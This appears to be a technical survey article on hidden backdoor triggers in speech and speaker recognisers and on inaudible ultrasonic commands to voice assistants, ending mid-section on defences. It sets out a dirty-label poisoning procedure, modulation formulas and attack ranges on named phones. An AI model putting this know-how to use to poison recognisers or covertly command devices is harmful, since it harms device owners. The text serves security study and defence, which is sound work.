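# Inaudible and ultrasonic backdoor triggers in speech and speaker recognition

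## What an audio backdoor is and where a sound can hide

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a machine-learning model. The model works normally until a particular signal, the trigger, appears in its input, and then it gives the answer the attacker chose. Researchers have planted backdoors in many kinds of model, including speech recognisers and speaker recognisers, which both take sound as input. A speech recogniser identifies words, and the voice assistants in phones, home speakers and cars depend on one. A speaker recogniser identifies people by their voices, and banks and phone makers use it to check who is calling or unlocking a device. *Backdoor Attacks against Voice Recognition Systems* (Yan, Lan and Yan, 2023) surveys the two together, which makes sense because both start from a microphone and share much of the processing after it.

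An attacker can hide a trigger in sound because microphones and computers register things that people don't hear. The trigger can be ultrasound, which is sound above about 20 kHz, the usual upper limit of human hearing. It can also be within the audible band and go unheard, either because a louder sound covers it or because it changes something in the recording that people can barely hear.

### Planting the backdoor

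Attackers usually get a backdoor in by poisoning the training data. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines poisoning attacks as those that take place while a model is in training. The opportunity is real enough. Recognisers learn from more recordings than most developers can collect, so developers take in crowdsourced clips, public datasets and models that someone else has already partly trained. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GDBack*, set out the procedure for a speaker recogniser, and it is much the same for other models:

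1. The attacker settles on a trigger and on a target, the answer the model should give whenever the trigger is present. In speaker identification the target is one of the people in the training set.
2. The attacker takes a small random selection of the training recordings, puts the trigger into each and changes each label to the target. A clip of Anna, with the trigger in it, now carries the label "Ben".
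3. The victim trains a model on the whole collection in the usual way. The attacker has no hand in this and need not know what kind of network it is.
4. Later the attacker puts the same trigger into a new recording of somebody else, and the model answers "Ben".

The model learns the backdoor in step 3. The poisoned clips come from many speakers saying different things, and they have only the trigger and the label in common. Training strengthens the model's response to any feature that helps predict the label, and the trigger predicts it almost perfectly. The clean clips don't contain the trigger, so they don't weaken this association, and the model can learn it without getting worse at its intended task.

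This is called dirty-label poisoning because the attacker changes the labels. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) points out that anyone who listens to the clip labelled "Ben" and hears Anna can detect the attack. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters only the audio and keeps the correct label, so inspecting the labels does not reveal the attack. NIST considers this the realistic case when someone outside the attacker's control does the labelling.

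Three figures describe how well a backdoor works. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered. Clean accuracy is the share of untouched test recordings that the model labels correctly. The attack success rate is the share of triggered recordings that the model labels as the target. Xiong and colleagues exclude recordings that already belong to the target from the attack success rate, because if the target is Ben, labeling a clip of him as "Ben" is not evidence of a backdoor.

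In *Can You Hear It?*, Koffas, Conti and colleagues (2021) tested an ultrasonic trigger on a recogniser of single spoken words. Their ten-word dataset held 21,312 one-second clips, of which about 13,640 were for training and the rest for validation and testing. They poisoned at most 80 of the training clips, a poisoning rate of 0.59%. Their smaller network had a clean accuracy of 90.13% without poisoning and 90.14%, on average, with 80 poisoned clips. On a test set of about 4,260 clips, that is a difference of less than half a clip. To illustrate the attack success rate with invented counts, suppose 3,800 of the test clips are of words other than the target word, "off". If the attacker adds the trigger to all of them and the model outputs "off" for 3,700, the attack success rate is 97.4%.

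An ordinary acceptance test misses a backdoor because of that stable clean accuracy. The developer checks the model on held-out clips, none of which contains the trigger, and gets the expected score. Clean accuracy isn't always stable, though. When Koffas and colleagues trained a larger network on thirty words, 80 poisoned clips lowered its average clean accuracy from 95.14% to 93.52%, with a wide spread between runs, so some of those models would have scored a little lower than expected.

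Attack success rates from different papers are not always comparable, even when their definitions sound alike. Koffas and colleagues say they computed theirs on the entire test set. If that includes clips of the target word, "off", a ten-word recogniser with no backdoor would score about 9 or 10% just by labelling those clips correctly. When the target is excluded, the baseline is close to zero: Xiong and colleagues gave a backdoored speaker recogniser 1,000 clean recordings of non-target speakers, and it identified 0.20% of them as the target. The difference matters much more for a weak attack than for one that scores 99%.

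Test results also depend on how the trigger gets into the recording. In a digital test, researchers add it directly to the audio file. In an over-the-air test, they play it through a loudspeaker and record it with a real microphone, so the room and the hardware can alter it. A high score in a digital test is therefore weak evidence that the trigger will work over the air.

### From the air to the model

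Sound is a fluctuation in air pressure. *DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes the small silicon microphones of phones and smart speakers, in which this pressure bends a thin membrane that faces a fixed plate. The membrane and plate form a capacitor, so the bending changes the capacitance and produces a varying voltage. One or more amplifiers enlarge the voltage, a low-pass filter removes the high frequencies, and a converter measures the voltage at regular intervals and stores the measurements as numbers.

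Manufacturers specify such microphones for 20 Hz to 20 kHz, but many ordinary microphones still pick up something at 22 kHz. A microphone's output is also not exactly proportional to its input, so suitably prepared ultrasound can produce a low-frequency signal inside the device, an effect called nonlinear demodulation. This happens before the low-pass filter, which then lets the signal through like any other low-frequency sound.

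The filter is there because samples can reproduce a signal fully only if it has no frequency components above half the sampling rate (Shimodaira, 2011). To capture a wave, the converter needs at least two measurements per cycle, one on the upswing and one on the downswing. The limit is therefore 8 kHz for audio sampled at 16 kHz, a common rate for speech recognition, and 22.05 kHz for audio sampled at 44.1 kHz, a common rate for music. Telephone audio, sampled at 8 kHz, contains no frequencies above 4 kHz.

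Frequencies above half the sampling rate appear in the recording as lower frequencies unless a filter removes them first. A 21 kHz tone sampled 16,000 times a second gives exactly the same numbers as a 5 kHz tone, because the two differ by one whole cycle per sample. Engineers call this aliasing, and they call the low-pass filter in front of the converter an anti-aliasing filter. With a good one, a 16 kHz recording of a room full of ultrasound contains none of it, provided the microphone and amplifier have not already shifted some of it into the low band.

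Audio sampled at 16 kHz can't contain a 21 kHz trigger, so Koffas and colleagues had to convert the original dataset from 16 kHz to 44.1 kHz before mixing in their tone. They note that public speech-to-text services accept 44.1 kHz, though it isn't the recommended rate.

Few recognisers read the stored numbers directly. A front end first turns them into a more compact description, and the standard recipe has barely changed in decades:

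- Software cuts the recording into short overlapping frames. Speech changes all the time, but over a few hundredths of a second it is close to steady. Koffas and colleagues used frames of 25 ms, starting every 10 ms.
- A Fourier transform splits each frame into its component frequencies. For each frequency it gives a magnitude (how strong the component is) and a phase (where in its cycle the component stands). The result is the short-time spectrum, and a plot of the magnitudes over time is a spectrogram.
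- The front end adds up the energy in a few dozen bands, spaced according to the mel scale. This is a scale of perceived pitch, on which steps that sound equal are equal. One common formula puts the frequency f (in Hz) at 1127 × ln(1 + f/700) mels.
- It takes the logarithm of each band's energy. Many modern networks use these log-mel values as they are. Others apply one more transform, a cosine transform across the bands, and get mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, or MFCCs.

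The network takes in the resulting grid of numbers, one column per frame, and outputs a word, a sentence or a description of a voice.

The mel scale squeezes the high frequencies together, so an ultrasonic trigger may fall in a single band. Suppose 40 bands, the number Koffas and colleagues used, cover the range from 0 to 22.05 kHz evenly on the mel scale. The top band then runs from roughly 18.5 kHz to 22.05 kHz, and a steady 21 kHz tone shows up only there. Most recordings have almost no energy at those frequencies, so even a quiet tone can multiply the band's energy many times over, and the logarithm turns that ratio into a large change in the band's value. No step in the calculation depends on whether a person can hear the tone.

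The other feature is the loss of phase. According to the *Speech Recognition Course*, a set of online teaching notes, feature extraction keeps only the magnitude. A trigger made of phase changes can still reach a network that takes spectral features. Xiong and colleagues built a trigger from a filter that shifts phase and ideally leaves magnitude unchanged, and it succeeded on 99.70% and 98.71% of read English recordings against two such networks. This probably works because discarding the phase within each frame doesn't discard the timing between frames. With their published filter settings, components near 4 kHz arrive about 12 ms late, which is longer than the usual 10 ms step between frames, so some of the energy lands in a different column of the grid.

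Some networks skip the front end and learn from the raw waveform. Everything that survived sampling is available to those, phase included.

Speaker recognition has an additional stage, enrolment, which Kamel and colleagues distinguish from training. In training, the model learns from many voices how to tell voices apart. In enrolment, a user records a few samples and the system stores a numerical description of them, called a voiceprint. At recognition, the system either compares a new recording with the stored voiceprint (verification) or picks the best match from a list of known people (identification). A closed-set identifier cannot answer "nobody", so it gives every input a name, which helps an attacker who wants it to return a particular one.

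### What people cannot hear

The 20 kHz limit of human hearing is a convention. Individual limits range from about 15 to 28 kHz and generally fall with age, so a child may hear a tone that their parents can't. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues kept their attack signals above 20 kHz and avoided the band from 18 to 20 kHz, which they described as "still audible to kids". Most adults hear this near-ultrasound band poorly or not at all, but calling a trigger in it inaudible requires specifying which listeners can't hear it.

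Whether people can hear a sound also depends on its loudness. The threshold of hearing, the lowest level at which a listener can detect a tone in quiet, varies with frequency. People are most sensitive around a few kilohertz, and above about 15 kHz the threshold climbs steeply, with no sharp cutoff. In laboratory tests, some listeners detected tones as high as 28 kHz once the level passed about 100 decibels, a sound pressure 100,000 times the standard reference for the faintest audible sound. An attacker who turns up an ultrasonic source to reach a distant microphone therefore can't assume that people won't hear it.

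Masking is the other way for a sound to go unheard, and it works at any frequency. A loud sound raises the hearing threshold for quieter sounds at nearby frequencies, more so for those above it than for those below. It also makes faint sounds harder to hear for about a tenth of a second after it ends, and for a much shorter time before it starts. MP3 and similar formats save space by storing masked components coarsely or not at all.

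Speech itself can hide a trigger. The attacker shapes the added signal to stay below the masked threshold at each moment, or keeps it under the noise floor, the level of background and device noise already present at each frequency. The recogniser's front end spaces its frequency bands on the mel scale, which is based on human hearing, but it doesn't usually model masking, so a component that no listener would notice still adds to the band energy. Masking works only while the covering sound is present, so a trigger hidden during a vowel can become audible in the pause that follows.

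### Three attacks that are easy to confuse

An attacker can abuse a recogniser with unheard or unnoticed sound in three quite different ways, and the literature doesn't always keep them apart.

An inaudible voice command consists of ordinary words. Zhang and colleagues used spoken commands to vary the strength of an ultrasonic tone, then played the result at phones and other devices. The tone is the carrier, and the low-frequency speech it carries is the baseband. People nearby heard nothing, but the microphone's nonlinearity recovered the speech, and recognisers including Siri, Google Now and Alexa carried out the commands. Nobody had tampered with the models, which responded correctly to the words "turn on airplane mode", and the fault lay in the microphone hardware.

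An adversarial perturbation exploits the model instead. The attacker takes a trained, unaltered recogniser and repeatedly adjusts a small added noise until the output changes. NIST classifies this as evasion, its term for attacks on a model after training. An attacker with full access to the model can compute how to adjust the noise. Otherwise, the attacker sends trial inputs and observes the outputs, and NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 of these trials. The noise is specific to that model, and often to one recording, although some perturbations also work on other models. Kamel and colleagues conclude that perturbations often fail when played through the air.

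An attacker chooses a backdoor trigger before training, and the model learns to respond to it during training, so the trigger doesn't have to be fitted to a finished model. It can be almost any signal that passes through the front end, even a plain tone, and the same trigger works on any input. The attacker needs access to the training data or the training process.

If the recogniser is replaced with one trained on clean data, behind the same microphone, the inaudible command still works, the perturbation may or may not, and the backdoor trigger has no effect. Keeping the original recogniser but switching to a microphone that does not demodulate ultrasound stops the inaudible command, but any trigger that can still reach the model can activate the backdoor.

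The 2023 survey *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* mixes backdoors with attacks on unpoisoned models. It describes backdoor attackers as people who embed inaudible signals in music clips or voicemail messages. Under that heading it discusses both the ultrasonic trigger of Koffas and colleagues and work that hid commands in music using adversarial perturbations. The adversarial work attacked models that nobody had poisoned, so it is not evidence about the dangers of poisoned data.

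Kamel and colleagues correctly put ultrasonic attacks on microphones in a different class from poisoning. But they list poisoning as arriving "over-the-line", in digital form. In a backdoor attack the poisoned files arrive that way, though the trigger can come later, through the air. An attacker could deliver the trigger with the same ultrasonic method used for inaudible voice commands, so an attack's use of ultrasound doesn't show which kind of attack it is.

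### Silent in the room, silent in the file

Whether a trigger is inaudible depends on who is listening and to what. It can be inaudible to a person standing near the microphone when the attacker plays the trigger, to a person who plays back the recording (for instance, someone who checks training clips before use), or to both.

Ultrasound that the microphone demodulates is inaudible in the room, but it is stored as ordinary low-frequency sound, which anyone who plays the recording can hear if it is loud enough. This matters little during the attack, since voice assistants act at once and hardly anyone reviews the audio. The greater risk of detection comes earlier, because the poisoned training clips have to contain something close to the demodulated sound, which a patient auditor with headphones might notice. The trigger does survive a 16 kHz recording, because it sits in the frequency band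 that such a recording keeps.

A pure 21 kHz tone that is recorded directly is inaudible both in the room and when the file is played. However, it survives only if the recording, storage and front end all preserve frequencies up to 21 kHz. A single conversion to a 16 kHz sampling rate, done properly, erases it.

Masked signals, phase changes and steganography (hiding information inside an ordinary-seeming file, for example in the last bit of each sample) mainly hide the trigger in the recording file. An attacker who can submit recordings digitally, through an upload or a network connection, doesn't need to play them aloud. If the attacker does, people nearby hear ordinary speech, but the loudspeaker, the echoes and the microphone that re-records it may destroy the trigger. Other triggers are audible but unobtrusive, such as a background noise that people expect in that place.

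Neither kind of inaudible trigger is invisible. On a spectrogram that extends to 22 kHz, a 21 kHz tone appears as a separate line far above the speech, and a simple measurement of energy above 20 kHz would flag the file. A phase trigger is much harder to see. Xiong and colleagues compared mel spectrograms of the same utterance with and without their phase trigger and found them visually close, with no conspicuous local anomaly.

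## Microphones found to convert ultrasound into ordinary sound, 2017 to 2026

Nonlinear demodulation comes from a small error in the microphone's response. The error hardly matters for speech and music but becomes significant with strong ultrasound. Engineers had treated it as distortion to eliminate. In 2017 three research groups, at the University of Illinois, Princeton and Zhejiang University, showed that the error was large enough to exploit in unmodified phones and smart speakers.

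### Two tones in, a third tone out

Let s stand for the sound that reaches the microphone. Engineers describe the amplified output as a series, A1·s + A2·s² + A3·s³ and so on, where A1 is the intended amplification and the later coefficients measure the error. Roy, Hassanieh and Roy Choudhury (2017), in *BackDoor*, found the third-order distortion barely above the noise, and most later work keeps only two terms:

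output = A1·s + A2·s²

The first term gives back the frequencies that went in. The squared term makes new ones, because multiplying two waves produces one wave at the sum of their frequencies and another at the difference. Write C(f) for a pure tone of strength 1 at f kHz, and let tones of 25 and 26 kHz arrive together, so that s = C(25) + C(26). Then

s² = 1 + ½C(50) + ½C(52) + C(51) + C(1)

The constant 1 is a steady voltage, which the circuit blocks. The low-pass filter removes the tones at 50, 51 and 52 kHz, along with the original 25 and 26 kHz tones passed by the linear term. That leaves a tone of strength A2 at 1 kHz, the difference between 26 and 25 kHz, which the converter digitizes like any other 1 kHz tone.

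Because the new tone comes from squaring the signal, doubling the pressure of the ultrasound makes the tone four times as strong. Quiet ultrasound therefore produces almost no tone, so everyday ultrasonic noise doesn't fill recordings with stray tones, and anyone who wants to use the effect has to play ultrasound loudly or from close by.

Roy and his colleagues tested both parts of this explanation. They played a 60 kHz tone and tapped a microphone circuit ahead of its filter. The tone was clearly present there, so the membrane and amplifier respond to frequencies far above those the recording can hold. They then played 45 and 50 kHz tones together at phones, a smartwatch, a video camera, hearing aids and a laptop. A 5 kHz tone, which they called the shadow, appeared in every recording. On a slide for their talk, they gave its level as 45 to 72 dB, depending on the type of device.

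### Speech on a carrier

To move speech instead of a single tone, the sender varies the strength of the carrier in step with the speech waveform, which is amplitude modulation. Let m be the speech, scaled to swing between −1 and 1 at most, and let fc be the carrier frequency. The transmitted sound is s = (1 + m)·C(fc). Squaring it gives (1 + m)² multiplied by ½ + ½C(2fc). The filter removes everything around twice the carrier frequency, and the microphone is left with

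recovered signal = ½·A2·(1 + 2m + m²)

The 1 is again a steady voltage, the 2m is the speech, and the m² is distortion. The 2m exists only because the sender transmits the steady carrier along with the speech. Without the carrier, s would be m·C(fc) and only the m² would remain, with every frequency doubled.

If m is a 1 kHz tone of depth 0.5, meaning that the carrier's strength rises and falls by half, then 2m is a 1 kHz tone of strength 1. The other term, m², is 0.25·C(1)², which equals 0.125 + 0.125·C(2). The recording therefore contains an unwanted 2 kHz tone at one eighth of the strength of the wanted tone, or about 18 dB below it. In general, the ratio of the unwanted tone's strength to the wanted tone's is a quarter of the depth. Shallower modulation lowers this ratio but also weakens the wanted tone.

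Speech contains many frequencies at once, and m² contains the sum and difference of every pair. A vowel has a fundamental at, say, 120 Hz and harmonics at 240, 360, 480 Hz and so on. Their sums and differences are also multiples of 120 Hz, so most of the distortion falls on top of the speech and changes the balance between harmonics, which helps distinguish one vowel from another. Roy, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Inaudible Voice Commands*, plotted the spectrum for the command "Alexa, mute yourself" and found the distortion weak and mostly underneath the voice, so a recogniser could still recognise the words.

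The squared term also adds energy at frequencies below the voice. Since m² is never negative, its short-term average is high while the speaker is loud and falls to zero in the pauses, so the recording gains a slow fluctuation that follows the loudness of the speech. Calculating the sums and differences of frequencies gives the same result, because a harmonic of a real voice is a band roughly 20 Hz wide, and the frequencies within that band differ by 0 to 20 Hz. A natural voice has almost no energy below 50 Hz, so this low-frequency energy is one of the traces a detector can look for.

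Senders can reduce the distortion by transmitting only one sideband. Amplitude modulation places a copy of the speech, called a sideband, on each side of the carrier. A 1 kHz tone on a 25 kHz carrier becomes tones at 24, 25 and 26 kHz. The unwanted 2 kHz tone is the difference between the outer two, so removing either one eliminates it. In the formula, m² becomes m² + n², where n is the speech with every component shifted by a quarter of a cycle. For a single tone of depth 0.5, this is 0.25·(cos² + sin²), which is constant and so has no 2 kHz component.

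With speech, using a single sideband is only a partial improvement, because it removes the distortion that extends up into the speech frequencies but not the low-frequency distortion. If m contains tones at 300 and 500 Hz, using both sidebands produces distortion at 200, 600, 800 and 1,000 Hz. With one sideband, the upper three components cancel, but the 200 Hz difference tone remains and is twice as strong for the same amount of recovered speech.

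Zhang and colleagues measured how much a real microphone distorts the word "Hey" using mel-cepstral distortion, a distance between two sets of MFCCs. Compared with the original, an ordinary recording of the word played aloud scored 3.1, and the version a phone recovered from ultrasound scored 7.6. Recognisers usually work with values below 8, so the recovered version was just within the usual limit.

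The simple square-law model fails on some devices. When Zhang and colleagues sent a modulated 400 Hz tone to a Nexus 7 tablet on the lower carrier frequencies, the components at 800 and 1,200 Hz came out stronger than the 400 Hz tone. A pure square law produces no 1,200 Hz component, and at full modulation depth its 800 Hz component has only a quarter of the amplitude of the 400 Hz tone. Higher-order terms probably contribute. A microphone that responds unevenly across the ultrasonic band can also weaken the carrier relative to its sidebands, which makes the distortion proportionally stronger.

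### Three demonstrations in 2017

*BackDoor* used the microphone's error to send data and jam recordings. Roy and colleagues chose the name because the error lets inaudible sound into the audible band, and it does not refer to backdoors in machine-learning models. As a data link, the system delivered 4 kilobits per second to a Samsung phone 1 m away, 2 at 1.5 m and 1 at 2 m. As a jammer, it covered a phone's recording with noise from up to 3.5 m away, and seven listeners and a speech recogniser then made out fewer than 15% of the words. Roy and colleagues estimated that an audible jammer would need to reach 97 dB, comparable to a jackhammer, to do the same.

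The jammer also exploited automatic gain control, the circuit that turns a microphone down when the input is loud. The circuit reacts to ultrasound before the filter removes it, so a strong ultrasonic tone makes the recorded voice fainter even if the tone has no other effect on the recording. An ultrasonic signal added to a person's speech, as with some backdoor triggers, can therefore make the speech too faint to pick up.

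In *Inaudible Voice Commands*, Song and Mittal (2017) targeted voice assistants, so the recogniser had to work directly on the microphone's output, with no further decoding. They repeated each command 50 times in a closed meeting room of about 6.5 by 4 m. An Android phone 3 m away carried out "OK Google, turn on airplane mode" all 50 times, and an Amazon Echo 2 m away added milk to a shopping list 40 times. They attributed the Echo's shorter range to the plastic cover over its microphone.

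Zhang and colleagues tested the widest set of products, trying their DolphinAttack on 16 devices and seven recognition systems. They tried to wake each assistant with its wake phrase and, separately, to give a command to an assistant that was already awake. They counted a command as successful only if the recogniser got every word right. The table gives the greatest distances at which the attack worked on some of the devices, in an office with about 55 dB of background noise.

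| Device | Command | Wake phrase |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 4s | 175 cm | 110 cm |
| Amazon Echo | 165 cm | 165 cm |
| Apple Watch | 111 cm | 164 cm |
| Galaxy S6 edge | 36 cm | 56 cm |
| iPhone 7 Plus | 18 cm | 12 cm |
| Audi Q3 (car) | 10 cm | not applicable |
| Nexus 5X | 6 cm | 11 cm |
| iPhone 6 Plus | failed | 2 cm |

Most of the devices have several microphones, and the group tested whichever one recovered the speech best, so the figures are best cases in that respect. The test was strict, though, because a ten-digit phone number is hard to get entirely right and an attacker could often manage with something shorter.

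Song and Mittal also used a Nexus 5X for a first demonstration. From 2 m away, their loudspeaker made the phone wake up and open its camera. Zhang and colleagues could not get commands to work on the same model from more than 6 cm away. The two groups used different loudspeakers and commands, and slightly different Android versions. A published range therefore depends on the source, command, room and device together, and it is risky to treat it as a property of the phone alone.

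### Louder ultrasound stops being silent

When Song and Mittal raised the power going into their loudspeaker about 2.6 times, the range grew about 1.6 times on both the phone and the Echo. Range therefore grew roughly with the square root of power, as expected if the microphone needs a fixed sound pressure to work and that pressure is inversely proportional to distance. By this rule, doubling the range takes four times the power, before allowing for losses in the air.

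Loudspeakers have the same flaw as microphones. A loudspeaker that plays a strongly modulated ultrasonic carrier also squares the signal, which makes the speech audible at the source. Roy and colleagues avoided amplitude modulation in *BackDoor* for this reason. They varied the carrier's frequency, kept its strength constant, and played a second, steady tone from a separate loudspeaker. Neither signal produces audible speech by itself, and the two mix only inside the microphone.

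They then played the results to seven people aged 27 to 38, seated 1 to 3 m away, who rated loudness from 0 to 10. Everyone rated the plain tones, the frequency-modulated signals and the noise zero. People could faintly hear the amplitude-modulated signal, which averaged 0.68 at its strongest, compared with 3.06 for an audible sound that produced the same level in the microphone. The panel was small and included no children or teenagers.

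Leakage can also come from the signal's lower sideband. Zhang and colleagues got an Apple Watch to obey "turn on airplane mode" with carriers at 20 and 21 kHz, but the sideband then extended below 20 kHz, and people could hear a sound like crickets. With the source 10 cm away, a phone or watch recognised their commands every time only when the ultrasound was well above 100 dB. Some listeners can hear ultrasound that loud, though the level would be lower for people further away.

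In 2018 Roy, Shen and colleagues tried to send inaudible commands over longer distances. They split the speech into narrow frequency bands, sent these from different speakers in an array of small loudspeakers, and sent the carrier from other speakers in the array. Each speaker still distorted its own signal, but the distortion of a narrow band consists mainly of very low frequencies, which people hear poorly. They estimated the total leakage at 5 to 10 dB below the threshold of hearing. On average, the wake word worked half the time from about 7.3 m, and the greatest distances were 8.2 m for Siri and 9.1 m for Samsung's assistant. Whole commands had a slightly shorter range. The test rooms had people in them and recorded household noises playing.

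The amplifier limited the range in those tests, so 9 m is not a physical maximum. The array could reach a device inside a house when the windows were open, but it failed when doors and windows were closed because the ultrasound lost too much strength passing through. Roy and colleagues left open whether more power would get it through, and whether very strong ultrasound might cause a similar distortion inside the human ear. Air is also slightly nonlinear, and engineers have built loudspeakers that use this to turn beams of ultrasound into audible sound on the way to a listener. At some level of power, even a loudspeaker that adds no distortion could therefore make the attack audible.

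### Ordinary loudspeakers and near-ultrasound

All of these experiments needed a loudspeaker made for high frequencies. Xia, Chen and Xu (2023), in *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (Nuit)*, instead sent commands from the loudspeakers already present in phones, computers, televisions and cars. The attacker no longer had to be in the room, because a website, an app or a video could make the victim's own equipment play the sound.

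Ordinary loudspeakers can produce little sound above 22 kHz, and many are already weak above 19 kHz. Xia and colleagues therefore used the band from 16 to 22 kHz. Siri did not respond to speech with a bandwidth below 6 kHz, and sending that speech with two sidebands would have taken 12 kHz and extended into plainly audible frequencies. They transmitted only the upper sideband, which fit within the 6 kHz band.

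Zhang and colleagues had predicted in 2017 that carriers just below 20 kHz would not work, because the microphone's filter would let the carrier and lower sideband into the recording. Xia and colleagues removed the lower sideband, and the recognisers discarded what remained above 16 kHz. Of the 17 devices they tested, ten phones, computers and speakers could play commands to their own microphones, and all but one device could receive commands from a loudspeaker on another device. In one demonstration, a web page opened on a desktop computer made a nearby Android phone open a smart lock.

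When a device's own loudspeaker plays the attack, there is very little time to give a command, because assistants mute or lower the loudspeaker once they detect the wake phrase. The four assistants took between 0.77 and 1.53 seconds to do this. The whole command had to fit into that gap, so some commands worked in English and Chinese but not in Spanish.

Some audio file formats can also remove the signal. MP3 and WMA discard most of what lies above 16 kHz, and commands in either format failed against every Apple device. They still worked on devices with Google Assistant, Alexa or Cortana, whose wake phrases need a smaller range of frequencies. AAC and the lossless formats WAV and AIFF preserved enough of the signal for the attack to succeed on all the vulnerable devices.

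"Inaudible" is a weaker claim here than in the 2017 work. Xia and colleagues kept the signal's level below the standard hearing curve, which describes typical listeners, and conceded that some young people may hear it. The signal starts at 16 kHz, which is even lower than the band that the Zhejiang group avoided.

### Distance, direction and the microphone

Ultrasonic commands weaken faster with distance than ordinary speech, for two reasons. Air absorbs ultrasound much more strongly, and the signal the microphone recovers depends on the square of the sound pressure. Doubling the distance halves the pressure, which cuts the recovered speech to a quarter, while an ordinary voice would drop to a half. This leaves little margin between a command that works and one that is too faint to distinguish from noise.

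Background noise also makes these attacks less reliable. Zhang and colleagues played recorded office, café and street sounds around an Apple Watch. The watch recognised "Turn on airplane mode" every time in office noise, 80% of the time in café noise and 30% in street noise, while "Hey Siri" succeeded at least 90% of the time in all three. Xia and colleagues found a similar pattern with two devices 25 cm apart and noise at 70 dB, where the wake phrase succeeded in 80% of trials and the command after it in 40%. Longer commands fail more often because a single misheard word can make the whole command fail. A backdoor trigger sent this way need not contain words, so these success rates are a poor guide to how well a trigger would work in noise.

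Direction should matter because ultrasound has a short wavelength, under 9 mm at 40 kHz. A source a few centimetres wide sends it out as a beam, and a hand or a phone case can block it. The published tests give limited evidence on the effect of direction. Zhang and colleagues pointed the device's microphone straight at the loudspeaker. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Ultrasonic Microphone Jammer* (2019) criticises the *BackDoor* jamming tests as limited, with the jammer pointed at a single microphone. Xia and colleagues varied the angle and found that commands succeeded at least 95% of the time in every position, but they used a phone's small loudspeaker at lower frequencies, so the test doesn't show how a narrow beam would behave across a room.

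The greatest variation comes from the receiving device. Xia and colleagues measured the distance at which at least 80% of attempts succeeded. Commands from one Samsung television worked on an LG phone 4.6 m away, but on an iPhone XR only from 35 cm away. The source also matters, as a phone's own loudspeaker reached another iPhone XR from only 3 cm. Two units of the same model seem to behave alike. Zhang and colleagues tested two iPhone SEs and measured maximum distances of 30 and 21 cm for commands, and 25 and 24 cm for the wake phrase.

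The iPhone 6 Plus resisted both groups' attacks, and Xia and colleagues investigated why. They played an 18 kHz tone at rising levels to that phone and an iPhone X and plotted the strength of the recorded signal. The signal stopped rising in proportion to the input at about 73 dB on the iPhone X but stayed proportional up to 115 dB on the iPhone 6 Plus. They concluded that the older phone's amplifier has a low gain and rarely gets near the level where it distorts. This would also explain how Zhang and colleagues could wake that phone with a much louder source 2 cm away.

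Xia and colleagues' explanation differs a little from the one in *BackDoor*, where Roy and colleagues treat nonlinearity mainly as something that sets in at high frequencies. Both can be true, since according to the 2018 work the effect needs high frequency and high power together. Xia and colleagues' evidence is also less direct than it looks, because they read the output from recorded files. Their curves therefore include the effects of everything between the membrane and the file, including any automatic gain control, so amplifier saturation is only one possible cause of the bend.

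A low-gain amplifier is a poor defense because it also makes quiet speech harder to detect. When Xia and colleagues played "Hey Siri" softly from 50 cm, with no attack under way, the iPhone 6 Plus woke in 10% of trials and the iPhone X and XR woke every time. They suggest that Apple raised the gain in later models to improve Siri's speech detection, which would have made those phones easier to attack. One resistant phone, the iPhone 6 Plus, isn't enough to show that sensitive microphones are always vulnerable.

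The newest target in these tests was a 2021 MacBook Pro. *Sirens' Whisper* (2026) reports that near-ultrasound can also reach language models that take speech as input. Older measurements are not enough to predict the distance at which a phone sold in 2026 would respond. A newer phone isn't necessarily safer, since the iPhone X came out three years after the iPhone 6 Plus and was much easier to attack.

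## Catching injected ultrasound at the microphone, 2018 to 2026

The low-pass filter in a phone comes after the amplifier, so strengthening it can't remove ultrasound that the microphone has already converted to an audible frequency. When tones of 25 and 26 kHz arrive together, the existing filter already removes everything except the 1 kHz difference tone. A sharper filter would leave the same tone, and one that also removed 1 kHz would remove part of every user's voice.

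The same filter would work well if placed before the nonlinear part. The converted signal scales with the square of the ultrasound's pressure, so cutting the pressure to a tenth (20 dB) cuts the converted signal to a hundredth (40 dB). An attacker could make up the loss by playing the ultrasound 20 dB louder, but Zhang and colleagues already needed more than 100 dB, so the attack would be much harder to keep silent.

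It is hard to place a filter ahead of the nonlinear part because researchers differ on which part that is. Kokalj-Filipovic, Kasher and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Acoustic BackDoor Transmission of Inaudible Messages Using Deep Learning*, attribute the nonlinearity to the amplifier, and its imperfections partly to cost-saving. Roy and colleagues include the membrane. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2020), in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, add the converter, whose level-comparing amplifiers and protective diodes can also shift high frequencies down. A manufacturer could put an electronic filter in front of the amplifier if that were the only source, but if the membrane contributes, something has to weaken the ultrasound before it reaches the membrane.

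### Stopping ultrasound before the membrane

In 2017, Zhang and colleagues proposed changing the hardware, either by designing microphones to suppress ultrasound or by adding a module before the low-pass filter to detect modulated commands and cancel the speech recovered from them.

Later groups tried to suppress the ultrasound with physical structures. Lloyd, Ludwikowski and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Inaudible Ultrasound Attacks on Voice Assistants With Acoustic Metamaterials*, made a filter of rigid plates with holes in them. Each hole resonates at a particular frequency and suppresses incoming sound at that frequency. In their experiments, combinations of holes distorted the attack signals enough to protect smart speakers and left ordinary sound unaffected. Ning, Wang and Tang (2025), in *MetaGuardian*, designed a similar structure that manufacturers could build into a device's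 enclosure without changing its electronics or software. They also intend it to stop adversarial audio and laser attacks on microphones.

Such a filter weakens a carrier equally whether it carries a few tones or a spoken command, so it would also work against a backdoor trigger. Because the holes work near their own frequencies, the filter has to cover every carrier an attacker might choose, and published attacks have used carriers from about 20 to 40 kHz. Near-ultrasound between 16 and 20 kHz is even harder to filter, since it lies within the band that manufacturers specify their microphones to record.

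Roy and colleagues thought the problem would be easy to solve if device makers accepted new hardware. They wrote that one extra ultrasonic microphone would be enough, because it would pick up the attack signal in the air. This check would not depend on speech, but it would have to distinguish attacks from harmless ultrasonic noise.

Another approach is to cancel the attack with more ultrasound. In 2019, He, Bian and colleagues built a transmitter that sends out a "guard" signal, which detects the injected command and can neutralise it. In *EarArray* (2021), Zhang, Ji and colleagues, of the Zhejiang group behind DolphinAttack, object that this method needs extra equipment and must emit ultrasound constantly. They list headaches, nausea and hearing loss among the possible effects on people, and expect the ultrasound to drive away pets.

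### Traces of the squared term

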